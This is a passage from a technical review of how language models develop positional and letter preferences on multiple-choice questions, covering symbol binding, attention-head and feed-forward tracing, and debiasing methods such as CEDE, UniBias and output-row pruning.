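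The gap also depended on the letter of the correct option. It was 22.4 points for A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. Ok and Lee suggest that accuracy falls less for D because D is closest to the passage. But D also comes before the passage, so the mask prevents it from attending to the passage, just as it does A. Another explanation is that models choose D more often when they can't use the passage well, which would reduce the loss of accuracy on questions where D is correct. This would fit the earlier finding that positional bias matters most when a model is uncertain.

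### From influence to a letter

Even a correct theory of how influence varies with position in a text wouldn't directly predict which option a model favors. A multiple-choice prompt begins with the question and ends with a token such as the colon after "Answer", so the options are at neither end of the U-shaped influence curve.

Suppose a prompt has six tokens: one for the question, one for each of the four options and one for the colon. The table shows how much each token contributes to the colon's state after two layers, each of which keeps half of every token's state. It compares equal attention with attention that halves with each token of distance.

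| Attention | Question | A | B | C | D | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Halving with distance | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

With equal attention, influence follows a U shape across the whole prompt but falls steadily from A to D. The rise at the end comes entirely from the colon's own state. With the distance penalty, influence rises from A to D. The same mask and residual connection can therefore give the advantage to either end of the list, depending on the attention pattern.

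More influence doesn't necessarily make an option more likely to be chosen. Herasimchyk and colleagues' measure records how strongly a token affects the prediction, but not in which direction. If option D has a large influence, its text could count heavily for or against it. The theory also treats the letters as ordinary tokens, so it can't explain a preference for the letter A that persists when A labels a different position. To explain a choice, researchers must find out what the network does with the information it gathers, for example by tracing the attention heads that determine the letter chosen or the components of hidden states that carry position.

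The architecture also cannot explain why models of the same design favor different letters, as Falcon-40B and its instruction-trained version did in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. The two models have the same mask, position encoding and number of layers, so the difference must come from the additional training.

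## Tracing and editing the attention heads that choose the letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to identify the correct option and then find its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. A positional bias could enter at either step, so it helps to know how the model normally gets from an option's text to its letter.

### Symbol binding

A model can lack this skill even when it has some of the knowledge a question requires. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on MMLU. They scored them both by the probability of each letter and by the probability of each option's text.

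| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored above chance only when it didn't have to answer with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues also asked questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matches a given word, where one of the options was that word. The two smaller models still scored at chance. They assigned their probability to A, B, C and D but didn't reliably pick the correct one.

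Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found when in training a model learns symbol binding. Their prompts state the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?") and then list yellow among four colors. Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from near chance to almost 100% accuracy on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At first, the right letter scored only slightly above the others, so a small letter preference could overturn its lead. The gap widened with further training. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that narrow leads may also explain why a small edit to GPT-2's weights can reduce its preference for A.

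### Heads that copy a letter

Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the parts of the largest Chinchilla model that produce the letter. The final hidden state is a sum of what the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added to it, so a letter's score can be split in the same way:

$$z_A = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c w_A \cdot c$$

Here $c$ is what one component adds at the last token, $w_A$ is the output vector for A, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,200 components including the feed-forward layers. Only 45 of them (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter.

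The most important of these heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copy that letter into the output. The letter's hidden state can't indicate whether the option is right, because the letter comes before the option's text and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and add information to the last token's hidden state. The correct letter heads use this information to form their queries.

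Suppose the third option is correct. The content gatherers would give the last token something like "third item", and the correct letter head would match this with the letter whose key means "third item" and copy that letter, C. Lieberum and colleagues found some evidence for this account. They reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions each without losing performance on ordinary questions. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and the specific letters A to D.

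Some of the other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct, and most of the 13 feed-forward layers mainly support one or two letters. These heads and layers are plausible sources of a letter preference, but Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers correctly and did not test whether these components bias its wrong answers.

### Activation patching

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, but the head may still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect with activation patching, which replaces one value inside the network with the value from a different prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this as follows:

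1. They ran a question with the right option at A, which the model answered correctly, and recorded the letter scores.
2. They ran the same question with the right option at B, which the model also answered correctly, and saved its hidden states.
3. They ran the first prompt again but replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the saved one from the second prompt.
4. They recorded how the letter scores changed, and repeated the third step for every layer.

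Suppose the scores for A and B are 12 and 8 in the first prompt and 8 and 12 in the second. If replacing the last token's hidden state after layer 10 in the first prompt with the one from the second leaves the scores at 12 and 8, the last token did not yet hold the answer at that layer. Later heads still read the options in the first prompt, where the correct one is at A. If the same replacement after layer 24 changes the scores to 8 and 12, the last token already held the answer, and the later layers only used it.

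In the instruction-trained version of Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, the change came at layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues then replaced the outputs of single components and traced the effect to one attention head in that layer. The letter's lead in score over the others grew mainly through attention in layers 26, 27 and 29, where only one to four of each layer's 32 heads had a noticeable effect. The feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters about equally. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue. The key layers were different in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

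Patching also confirmed most of the Chinchilla results. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. But the two heads with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when patched individually, possibly because later components compensate for a change in an earlier one. If so, patching a single head would underestimate its role.

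### Place first, letter later

Moving the correct option from A to B changes both its letter and its position, so the experiment above can't show which one the head in layer 24 carries. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also patched between a prompt with the letters A to D and one with the numbers 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position, and found that the key layer was then 29. They suggest that layer 24 supplies the option's position and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position.

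Unusual letters gave a similar result. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and the model switched to the right letters only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. The models seem to have learned to turn "first option" into "A", but they can correct this when the prompt uses other letters.

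Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found the same sequence with a different method. They trained linear classifiers to predict the right option from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on school science questions. Then they shuffled the letters without moving the options. The classifiers could still predict the right option's place from the hidden states at the line break after the last option, but they could not predict its new letter. From late-layer hidden states near the end of the prompt, they could predict the letter but no longer the place.

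If models work in these two steps, a place preference could arise when the model selects an option and a letter preference when it converts the choice into a letter. This would explain how one model can have both preferences, and how they can work against each other, as Zheng and colleagues suggested for Llama 2. It is still a hypothesis, because Wong and colleagues did not measure positional bias and Wiegreffe and colleagues analyzed only questions that the models answered correctly. The closest to a direct observation comes from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which leaned clearly towards A at layer 20, whatever the correct letter. This lean had mostly gone by layer 22, so a model can have a letter preference in its middle layers that doesn't affect its answer.

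### Is correctness stored on each option?

A simple account of the first step is that the model marks each option as right or wrong as it reads it, and the last token then attends to the one marked right. Wong and colleagues found such a signal in the hidden state at the line break after each option. A classifier trained on these states from science questions could tell right options from wrong ones, and in the middle and late layers it also worked perfectly on the color questions.

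This can't be the whole mechanism, because whether an option is right may depend on text that comes after it. Suppose the question is "Which of these numbers is the largest?" and the options are 7, 12, 5 and 9. At the end of the first option, 7 is the only number the model has processed, so it can't yet determine whether 7 is the largest. If the question comes after the options, none of the options can carry a useful mark, yet some Llama 3 models answer such prompts almost as well as prompts with the question first. Nearly the same heads contribute most to the letter in both cases. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the model could identify the right option in different ways and still use the same heads near the output to produce the letter.

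Wong and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that models do use the signal when it is available. Suppose white is the right answer and stands at A in one prompt and at C in another. They changed the signal in the second prompt so that A looked right and C looked wrong, and left the rest of the hidden states alone. They measured the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{second}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{second}}}$$

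where $z$ is the score of the letter that was correct in the first prompt. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the score rose all the way to its level in the first prompt. The result was 0.75 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen. When they exchanged the letters instead of the option texts, it was 0.87 and 0.45. So the signal strongly affects the answer, but more in one model than in the other.

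A model could solve the largest-number problem by comparing the options after it has read them all. By the line break after the last option, the classifiers could already identify the largest number's position, but the answer barely changed when Wong and colleagues patched that information there. The same kind of edit had a large effect only at the last token of the prompt. So the information may be present at the line break without the model using it in that form.

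Another possibility is that the model stores a summary of each option's content with that option and makes the comparison at the last token. This would work even when the question comes last. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) studied heads that seem to do this in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each option, they calculated the dot product of the last token's query and the key at the line break after the option, leaving out the position encoding. They took the option with the highest value as the head's answer.

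On HellaSwag, a single head chosen this way was up to 27.4 points more accurate than the model's own output. Setting the important heads' output to zero reduced the models' accuracy almost to chance, so these heads affect the answer. The gains in accuracy suggest that later layers sometimes replace a correct choice with a wrong one. But Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the heads sometimes favor certain options too, in a pattern that partly matches the model's overall bias, so some of the bias is already present when the model selects an option.

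### Other symbols in place of A to D

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) studied errors in symbol binding by changing only the symbols beside the options. They tested five open models on MMLU and on RACE-Middle and RACE-High, which contain reading-comprehension questions from Chinese middle and high school exams. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and RACE-Middle.

| Model | Benchmark | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
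|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 36.5% | 25.5% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| | RACE-Middle | 46.9% | 26.0% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 50.1% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| | RACE-Middle | 65.2% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | MMLU | 62.6% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| | RACE-Middle | 83.8% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 60.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| | RACE-Middle | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
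| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 58.3% | 43.2% | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| | RACE-Middle | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

Yang and colleagues found an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst symbols. The largest gap was 25.9 points, for Mistral-7B on RACE-Middle. Roman numerals account for most of the difference. Without them, the average gap over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark is 3.6 points, and Mistral's largest is 2.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may confuse the numeral "i" with the pronoun "I". The results show that symbol binding can fail badly with certain symbols, but they are much weaker evidence that models are sensitive to any change of symbol.

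With Roman numerals, Llama-2-7B scored between 25% and 27% on all three benchmarks. A model would score about the same by guessing or by always choosing the same symbol, so overall accuracy can't show whether the model strongly preferred one symbol.

### Path patching in Llama-2-7B

To find the heads involved, Yang and colleagues used path patching, a variant of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on the output. They ran a question with one set of symbols and saved every attention head's output. They then replaced one head's output with what it produced when the same question used different symbols, while holding the other heads at their saved values. Otherwise, the replacement could change the outputs of later heads, and the measured effect would include those changes.

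They calculated each head's effect from the score of the correct symbol:

$$e = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{reference}}}{z_{\text{reference}} - z_{\text{changed}}}$$

Suppose the score is 10 with the reference symbols and 5 with the changed ones, and replacing one head's output lowers the score of 10 to 9.7. The effect is −0.3/5, or −0.06, so this head accounts for 6% of the difference. Yang and colleagues averaged the effect over many questions and counted a head as important if the average was below −0.04.

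Few of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads passed this threshold, and nearly all of those were in layers 15 to 25 of 32. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. The two heads with the largest effects, in layers 18 and 24, attended almost only to the option symbols. At the last token, the layer 18 head attended most to the symbol that the model then chose. Two heads with much smaller effects spread their attention over the text of the question and options.

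Yang and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to the symbols because the important heads focus too much on them. But Chinchilla's correct letter heads have the same attention pattern, and that model uses them to answer correctly. The patching results also have a more ordinary explanation. When the symbols change from A–D to i–iv, a head that correctly copies the right symbol will copy "i" instead of "A". Patching its output into the original prompt lowers the score of A, so the head appears important even if it works perfectly. Path patching shows that these heads help determine the symbol, but not that they cause the lower accuracy with Roman numerals.

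*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The paper reports that four heads consistently concentrated their attention on one option's symbol, and that how strongly they did so varied with the set of symbols. This evidence concerns only attention and doesn't show that the variation changed the answers.

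Yang and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by setting the output of the 32 heads with the largest effects to zero in Llama-2-7B. They measured accuracy with four sets of symbols on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose in seven of the 12 combinations and fell in five. It rose by 1.2 points on average, but only because of the results with one set, the Roman numerals. With the other three sets, it fell by 0.7 points on average.

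The small loss is still surprising, given that Tulchinskii and colleagues' models fell almost to chance without their selecting heads. One reason may be that Llama-2-7B's accuracy had little room to fall, since it was only 36.5% on MMLU with the usual letters. The two teams also selected their heads by different criteria, and other heads may have partly compensated.

### CEDE

Yang and colleagues used their measurements to design an edit called CEDE (causal effect driven debiasing). It changes the output of the same 32 heads while the model runs and needs no training. They assumed that a head's output $v$ is the sum of a fixed bias and a part that depends on the answer. They averaged $v$ over 1,000 MMLU and RACE questions with different symbols and answers, which should cancel out the answer-dependent parts and leave an estimate of the bias, $\bar v$.

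CEDE doesn't subtract the bias. It makes the rest of the head's output larger:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\,\hat e\,(v - \bar v)$$

The weight $\hat e$ depends on the head's measured effect, and $\alpha$, which Yang and colleagues fixed at 20, sets the overall strength. The weights average 1 over the 32 heads, so a typical head's deviation from its average becomes 21 times as large. If one number in a head's average output is 1.0 and its value for the current question is 1.2, the edit changes the 1.2 to 5.2. The bias remains but is now small compared with the question-specific part.

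Yang and colleagues wanted to edit heads with larger effects more strongly. At first the edit applied to just a few heads, so they passed the effects through a softmax to spread it more evenly. This leaves little of the intended difference in strength between heads. If the effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.20, for example, the weight of the head with the largest effect would be only 17% above that of the head with the smallest.

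The next table compares CEDE with switching the heads off and with replacing each head's output by its average. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Symbols | Unedited Llama-2-7B | Heads set to zero | Heads set to average | CEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 41.0% | −1.3 | −3.5 | +1.6 |
| i–iv | 26.2% | +7.1 | +3.5 | +9.6 |
| 1–4 | 35.9% | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
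| x1–x4 | 43.3% | −1.7 | −1.6 | +0.8 |

CEDE raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases and cut the average gap between the best and worst symbols from 17.0 to 8.6 points. Replacing the heads' output with its average lowered accuracy with every set except the Roman numerals, which suggests that the part of the output specific to each question is useful and worth strengthening. But switching the heads off produced almost three quarters of CEDE's gain on Roman numerals. For the usual letters, the gain was 1.6 points.

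When the prompt included a solved example, CEDE's gains on MMLU were 1.1 points for A–D and 8.1 for Roman numerals, and results for the other two symbol sets hardly changed. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the heads' measured effects, which scored 1.6 points lower on average and kept most of its remaining benefit on Roman numerals. Results also depended on the strength of the edit, $\alpha$. On RACE-Middle with Roman numerals, a value of 3 already helped noticeably, but at 100 the model produced noise instead of valid symbols.

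Yang and colleagues tested CEDE only on Llama-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, and took the averages from the same benchmarks they used for testing. They acknowledge that estimating a bias for every possible set of symbols is impractical and argue that developers should address the problem during pretraining.

### Symbols and order

Changing A to "i" leaves the first option first, so Yang and colleagues' experiments can't detect a preference for a position. A model could score equally well with every set of symbols and still favor the first option in all of them. The experiments also don't measure a preference for A over B, because all four letters change together. CEDE might reduce either preference if the average output $\bar v$ contains it, but Yang and colleagues don't report flip rates or accuracy at each letter, which would show whether it does.

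Studying a head's preference for certain positions requires prompts in which the content moves. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes a test that swaps two blocks of a prompt and compares each head's attention before and after. A head follows position if its attention stays on the same places, and content if its attention moves with the blocks. On a task of matching entities with their attributes, Gemma 2 2B's early-layer heads mostly followed position and its late-layer heads mostly followed content.

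A model has to locate each option to find its letter, so a head that follows position isn't necessarily biased. To test whether such a head contributes to positional bias, researchers could use a question on which the model changes its choice when the options are reordered. They would run the model on the new ordering, but replace the head's output with its output from the original ordering. If this restored the original choice, that head would be part of the cause.

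## Tracing and editing feed-forward weights and hidden-state magnitudes

An attention head has to read the options before it can affect the answer letter, but a feed-forward layer could favor A without any information about them. If almost every multiple-choice prompt activates a feed-forward value vector that points towards A, the model will lean towards A on almost every question.

Researchers look for such vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's last scoring step to a vector from somewhere inside the network. For the letter A, with output vector $w_A$, it puts another vector $x$ in place of the final hidden state:

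$$\text{lens}_A(x) = w_A \cdot \text{norm}(x)$$

Here $x$ could be a value vector or the output of a head or layer, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it scores the tokens. The result shows which tokens $x$ would favor if it alone determined the output. It covers only the direct effect of $x$ and leaves out anything that later layers do with it.

### GPT-2's preference for A

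Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, used the logit lens on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tested five sets of questions. Two came from tasks that GPT-2 does well as plain text: working out which of two people received something, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The other three were ARC, CSQA and a set of logic puzzles about three objects. They left out every question whose correct answer was A, so an answer of A was always wrong.

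| Share of A answers | Two people (2 options) | Logic puzzles (3 options) | Years (4 options) | ARC (4 options) | CSQA (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45.5% | 63.0% | 32.1% | 54.6% | 34.8% |
| Medium | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 81.5% |
| Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| XL | 85.8% | 17.0% | 98.0% | 69.9% | 97.7% |

GPT-2 Medium and Large almost always chose A. The other two models were less consistent, and GPT-2 XL chose A less often than chance on the logic puzzles. On questions made of random words, the four models still chose A 65% to 100% of the time, so the preference doesn't depend on the content of the question. Because A always came first, these counts could reflect a preference for the letter or for the first position.

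### Finding a vector that favors A

Li and Gao then took the questions on which a model had wrongly chosen A and searched for the value vectors responsible.

1. They applied the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer at the last token and subtracted the correct letter's score from A's. The difference was largest in late layers, such as layer 34 of GPT-2 Large, whose layers run from 0 to 35.
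2. Within those layers, they ranked the value vectors by the size of their contribution, $|m_n|\,\lVert v_n \rVert$, where the coefficient $m_n$ is how strongly the prompt activates the vector and $\lVert v_n \rVert$ is the vector's length, and took the top ten.
3. They kept the vectors for which the lens score of A was more than 4 above that of the correct letter.

Together, the last two steps pick out large contributions that favor A. The size of a contribution doesn't depend on its direction, so a vector with a coefficient of 3 and a length of 4 scores 12 whether it favors A, D or a comma. The lens score depends on direction, but its rescaling step removes the vector's length, so a barely activated vector gets the same score as a strongly activated one that points the same way.

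In GPT-2 Large, which has about 184,000 value vectors, this search found the same one, at index 1541 of layer 34, on all five sets of questions. The tokens it favored most were "A", "An" and fragments such as "Aires", which suggests a preference for the letter A more than for the first position. The evidence from the other models is less specific. The main vector in GPT-2 Medium favored "a", "an" and "another", so part of the preference for A may come from the English article. Another vector in that model, which the search found less often, favored "first" and "1".

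This evidence is weaker because Li and Gao analyzed only cases in which A scored higher than the correct letter. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they describe the study as an analysis of "the failing cases". Each letter's final score is the sum of what the components add, so some components had to favor A in these cases, whatever the reason for the error. To show that a vector causes a general preference for A, Li and Gao would also need to measure how active it is when the model answers correctly.

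### Rewriting the vector

Li and Gao next changed the vectors they had found. They subtracted the output vector of A and added eight times the output vector of another letter, $w_c$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - w_A + 8\,w_c$$

The table gives accuracy after they edited one vector in each model.

| Model | Two people | Logic puzzles | Years | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
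| Medium | 99.4% | 97.1% | 30.6% | 56.8% | 26.9% |
| Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| XL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% |

These figures come only from questions that the unedited model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy before the edit was necessarily zero. On the two-person questions, the correct answer was always B, so any edit that made the model answer B instead of A would score 100%, even if the model ignored the question.

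With more options, suppressing A isn't enough to explain the scores. After the edit, GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, answered every ARC question in this set correctly, while the far more capable GPT-3.5-turbo scored 84.3% on ARC in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Removing a preference for A can't teach a model science. Most likely, $w_c$ was the output vector of each question's correct letter, which would mean that the edit supplied the answer. This fits the paper's notation and would explain the similar results on the tenth of the questions that Li and Gao held out. It would also make the edit useless on questions whose answers aren't known.

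Most of the effect does seem to come from the added letter. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of $w_c$ added, $m$ the vector's coefficient and $s$ the model's scaling factor. Leaving aside any effect on later layers, the edit changes the correct letter's lead over A by

$$\frac{m}{s}\,(w_c - w_A)\cdot(\lambda w_c - w_A) = \frac{m}{s}\,(\lambda + 1)\left(\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_c \cdot w_A\right)$$

if the two output vectors have the same length, $\lVert w \rVert$. With $\lambda = 8$, eight ninths of the change comes from adding the correct letter and only one ninth from removing A. When Li and Gao reduced $\lambda$ to 2 and removed as much of A as before, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from 100% to 1.3% on ARC and to zero on the two-person questions. GPT-2 Large still scored 99.9% on the two-person questions but only 37.5% on ARC.

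The original vector $v$ doesn't appear in this formula. The same edit to any other strongly activated vector would directly raise the correct letter by a similar amount, whatever that vector originally favored. So the high scores after the edit don't show that $v$ caused the preference for A. A better test would remove $v$ without adding anything, then compare the result with removing an equally active vector from the same layer.

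The test excluded questions whose correct answer was A, so a model that could no longer answer A would have received full marks. Such a model would get every question with that answer wrong, which is about a fifth of the ARC and CSQA training sets. According to the paper, GPT-2 XL's held-out logic set contains three questions, but some of the reported accuracies on it, such as 84.6%, are impossible with that number.

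Li and Gao tested the edited models' general ability only on the original plain-text versions of the two-person and year tasks. Average accuracy was 79% to 91% on the two-person task and 96% to 99% on the year task. Neither task tests whether the edited models can still write ordinary text. Li and Gao acknowledge that the edit does some damage and call for a less harmful method.

### Swapping attention weights

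Li and Gao also used the logit lens to find attention heads that favored A. In two such heads in GPT-2 Small, the final colon attended more to the letter A than to the correct letter. They tried to correct this by swapping the two attention weights.

In GPT-2 Medium, this swap in one head corrected 92.5% of the two-person questions, but only 24.3% of the ARC questions and 1.7% of the CSQA questions. In the other three models, it never corrected more than 13% of any set and usually corrected almost none. Li and Gao conclude that feed-forward layers contribute more to the preference than heads do.

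The comparison is unequal, however, because the swap only redistributes one head's existing attention, while the rewritten vector can add the correct letter at any strength the researchers choose. Like the rewriting, the swap requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can be used to test causes but not as a remedy.

### Switching off steady contributions

A practical remedy has to find the biased components without knowing the answer to the question being asked. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) propose looking for components that push towards the same letter on every question and setting their output to zero. CEDE instead keeps the heads and strengthens the part of their output that varies.

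They began with Llama-2-7B on ARC. To measure the feed-forward layers' overall bias toward each answer letter, they applied the logit lens to the value vectors without any prompt and added up each letter's scores, counting only vectors that ranked an answer letter among their top ten tokens. A had the highest total. They also found an attention head that consistently favored the first option, whichever one was correct. Since the first option is usually labeled A, both tendencies favor A.

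This would fit the idea that a position preference arises when heads select an option and a letter preference arises separately, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The total for the feed-forward layers gives a vector the same weight however often real prompts activate it. The head still favored the first option after the options were reordered, but that shows a position preference only if the letters moved with the texts.

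Zhou and colleagues treat a value vector or head as biased if it meets three conditions on a small sample of questions:

- Its lens scores for the answer letters are high in total, so it has something to do with the answer.
- Those scores are uneven, so it favors some letters over others.
- Its contribution hardly changes from one question to the next.

They measure the third condition with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a value vector's coefficients divided by their mean. A vector with coefficients of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 on four questions has a coefficient of variation of 0.035 and adds nearly the same amount every time. One with coefficients of 0.1, 4.0, 0.2 and 3.7 has the same mean but a coefficient of variation of 0.93, so its contribution depends on the question. For the second condition, the paper's formula averages signed deviations from the mean,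 which always gives zero, so the team presumably used absolute or squared deviations.

Each condition needs a threshold. Zhou and colleagues try many combinations of thresholds on 20 labeled examples per letter and keep the one that makes the average letter scores most even. They then switch off the components that this combination selects and leave them off for all later questions, which adds no running time. Unlabeled examples also work, but the method needs about twice as many.

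The table gives accuracy on the two benchmarks with lettered options. It also includes contextual calibration, an older method that adjusts the output probabilities without changing the network.

| Method | 7B, ARC | 7B, MMLU | 13B, ARC | 13B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama-2 | 51.9% | 41.7% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 53.1% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 50.8% |
| Value vectors off | 51.9% | 42.6% | – | – |
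| Heads off | 53.0% | 44.7% | – | – |
| Both off | 53.1% | 44.8% | 66.8% | 53.6% |

On multiple-choice questions, UniBias helped the smaller model a little and the larger one hardly at all. Its average gain over the 12 datasets tested was about 3 points for each model, but the largest gains came from other tasks, such as classifying questions by topic or judging the sentiment of film reviews. On ARC and MMLU, most of the improvement in the 7B model came from switching off attention heads. Switching off feed-forward value vectors alone added 0.02 points on ARC and 0.9 on MMLU. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's view that feed-forward layers matter more, although the two studies used different models and edits.

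It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced sensitivity to option order. Every prompt in these tests began with one solved example per letter, and models often lean towards the answer in the last example. In a sentiment task, Zhou and colleagues found an attention head in layer 16 that put most of its weight on the last example regardless of its content. Switching off such heads could raise accuracy without making the model less sensitive to option order. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of the 7B model's MMLU accuracy across five choices of examples fell from 2.3 points to 0.2. The main results don't include flip rates or accuracy by letter, which would separate the two effects.

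Some of the biased heads seem to be shared across tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed a fixed set of heads that their method had often selected, instead of choosing new ones for each task, the 7B model still scored 44.2% on MMLU.

The third condition also limits what this approach can achieve beyond calibration. If a component adds the same amount to A's score on every question, subtracting that amount from A's final score would cancel the component's direct effect just as well as switching it off. Switching it off has an advantage only if the component also causes errors in later layers, or if it sometimes helps the wrong letter in ways that a constant can't correct.

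### Pruning the output matrix

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited the network's final matrix, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the multilingual Bloomz-7B.

Bias node pruning starts by showing a model the same question with its options in different orders. The method averages the hidden states from the orderings the model got wrong, then subtracts the average for the orderings it got right. Because the question and options are the same in both groups, the difference should reflect the effect of order. Averaging this difference over 32 questions gives a bias vector, $b$, which was largest in the last layers.

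They use only questions that a model answers correctly in half to two thirds of the orderings. Phi-3-mini's radiator question would not qualify, because the model answered it correctly in only one of four rotations. The method therefore learns from moderately unstable questions, not the most strongly biased ones. The vector may capture uncertainty as well as bias, since a model is probably less certain in the orderings it gets wrong.

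Each number in the hidden state has its own row in the output matrix $W$, with one weight for every token in the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues score each row by

$$\sum_j b_i W_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the row and $j$ runs over all tokens, and set the highest-scoring rows to zero. They removed 32 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral and 128 in Bloomz. The model then ignores those numbers in the hidden state whenever it scores a token. Choi and colleagues give the share of deleted weights as 0.002%. In Llama-3, though, 32 rows with 128,256 weights each come to about 0.05% of the model's 8 billion.

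This score isn't well suited to finding a letter preference, because it adds up a row's effect on the whole vocabulary. Suppose $b_i$ is 1. A row with a weight of 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and zero for everything else would move the two letters one point apart but score zero. A row with a weight of 0.01 for every token would score about 1,283, although raising all tokens equally changes no probability. Comparing only the letters' weights with one another would be more direct.

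Even so, pruning improved two of the three models. The table shows accuracy on ARC, with CKLD in brackets. CKLD, which Choi and colleagues introduced, measures how far the distribution of letters a model chooses is from that of the correct answers. The bottom two rows include their second remedy, an added "I don't know" option.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Bloomz-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.3% (0.494) | 43.9% (0.283) | 67.4% (0.040) |
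| Pruned | 56.7% (0.302) | 46.8% (0.191) | 67.2% (0.040) |
| Extra option | 60.7% (0.231) | 48.9% (0.147) | 69.8% (0.019) |
| Both | 65.3% (0.124) | 48.8% (0.088) | 69.5% (0.019) |

Pruning had almost no effect on Mistral on any of the three benchmarks: ARC, CSQA and MMLU-Redux (a corrected selection of MMLU questions). In all three models, the extra option raised ARC accuracy more than pruning did.

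A bias vector from one benchmark also worked on others. The vector from ARC reduced Llama-3's CKLD on CSQA by 36%, while the one from CSQA reduced it by only 22%. The vector may capture a general preference, or the exact vector may matter little and pruning other rows would have helped as well. Pruning 32 rows at random would test this, but the main results include no such comparison.

### The "I don't know" option

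Choi and colleagues found that the models chose letters more unevenly on questions they answered wrongly. They reasoned that a model might rely less on its preference for certain letters if it could express uncertainty, as people do in surveys. They therefore added "I don't know" to the list and took the most probable of the other options as the answer, which requires no access to the network's internals.

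The wording of the extra option matters. On MMLU-Redux, Llama-3's accuracy rose by 6.5 points with "I don't know" combined with pruning, by 3.8 with "I know the answer" and by 0.6 with "None of the above". Mistral's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 9.7% with "I know the answer". Since an option that claims knowledge also helped Llama-3, its gains may not come only from expressing uncertainty. Llama-3 favored D, the last of the four options. If the new option came after D, D was no longer last, which would weaken any preference for the end of the list. This can't explain the gains for Bloomz, which favored A.

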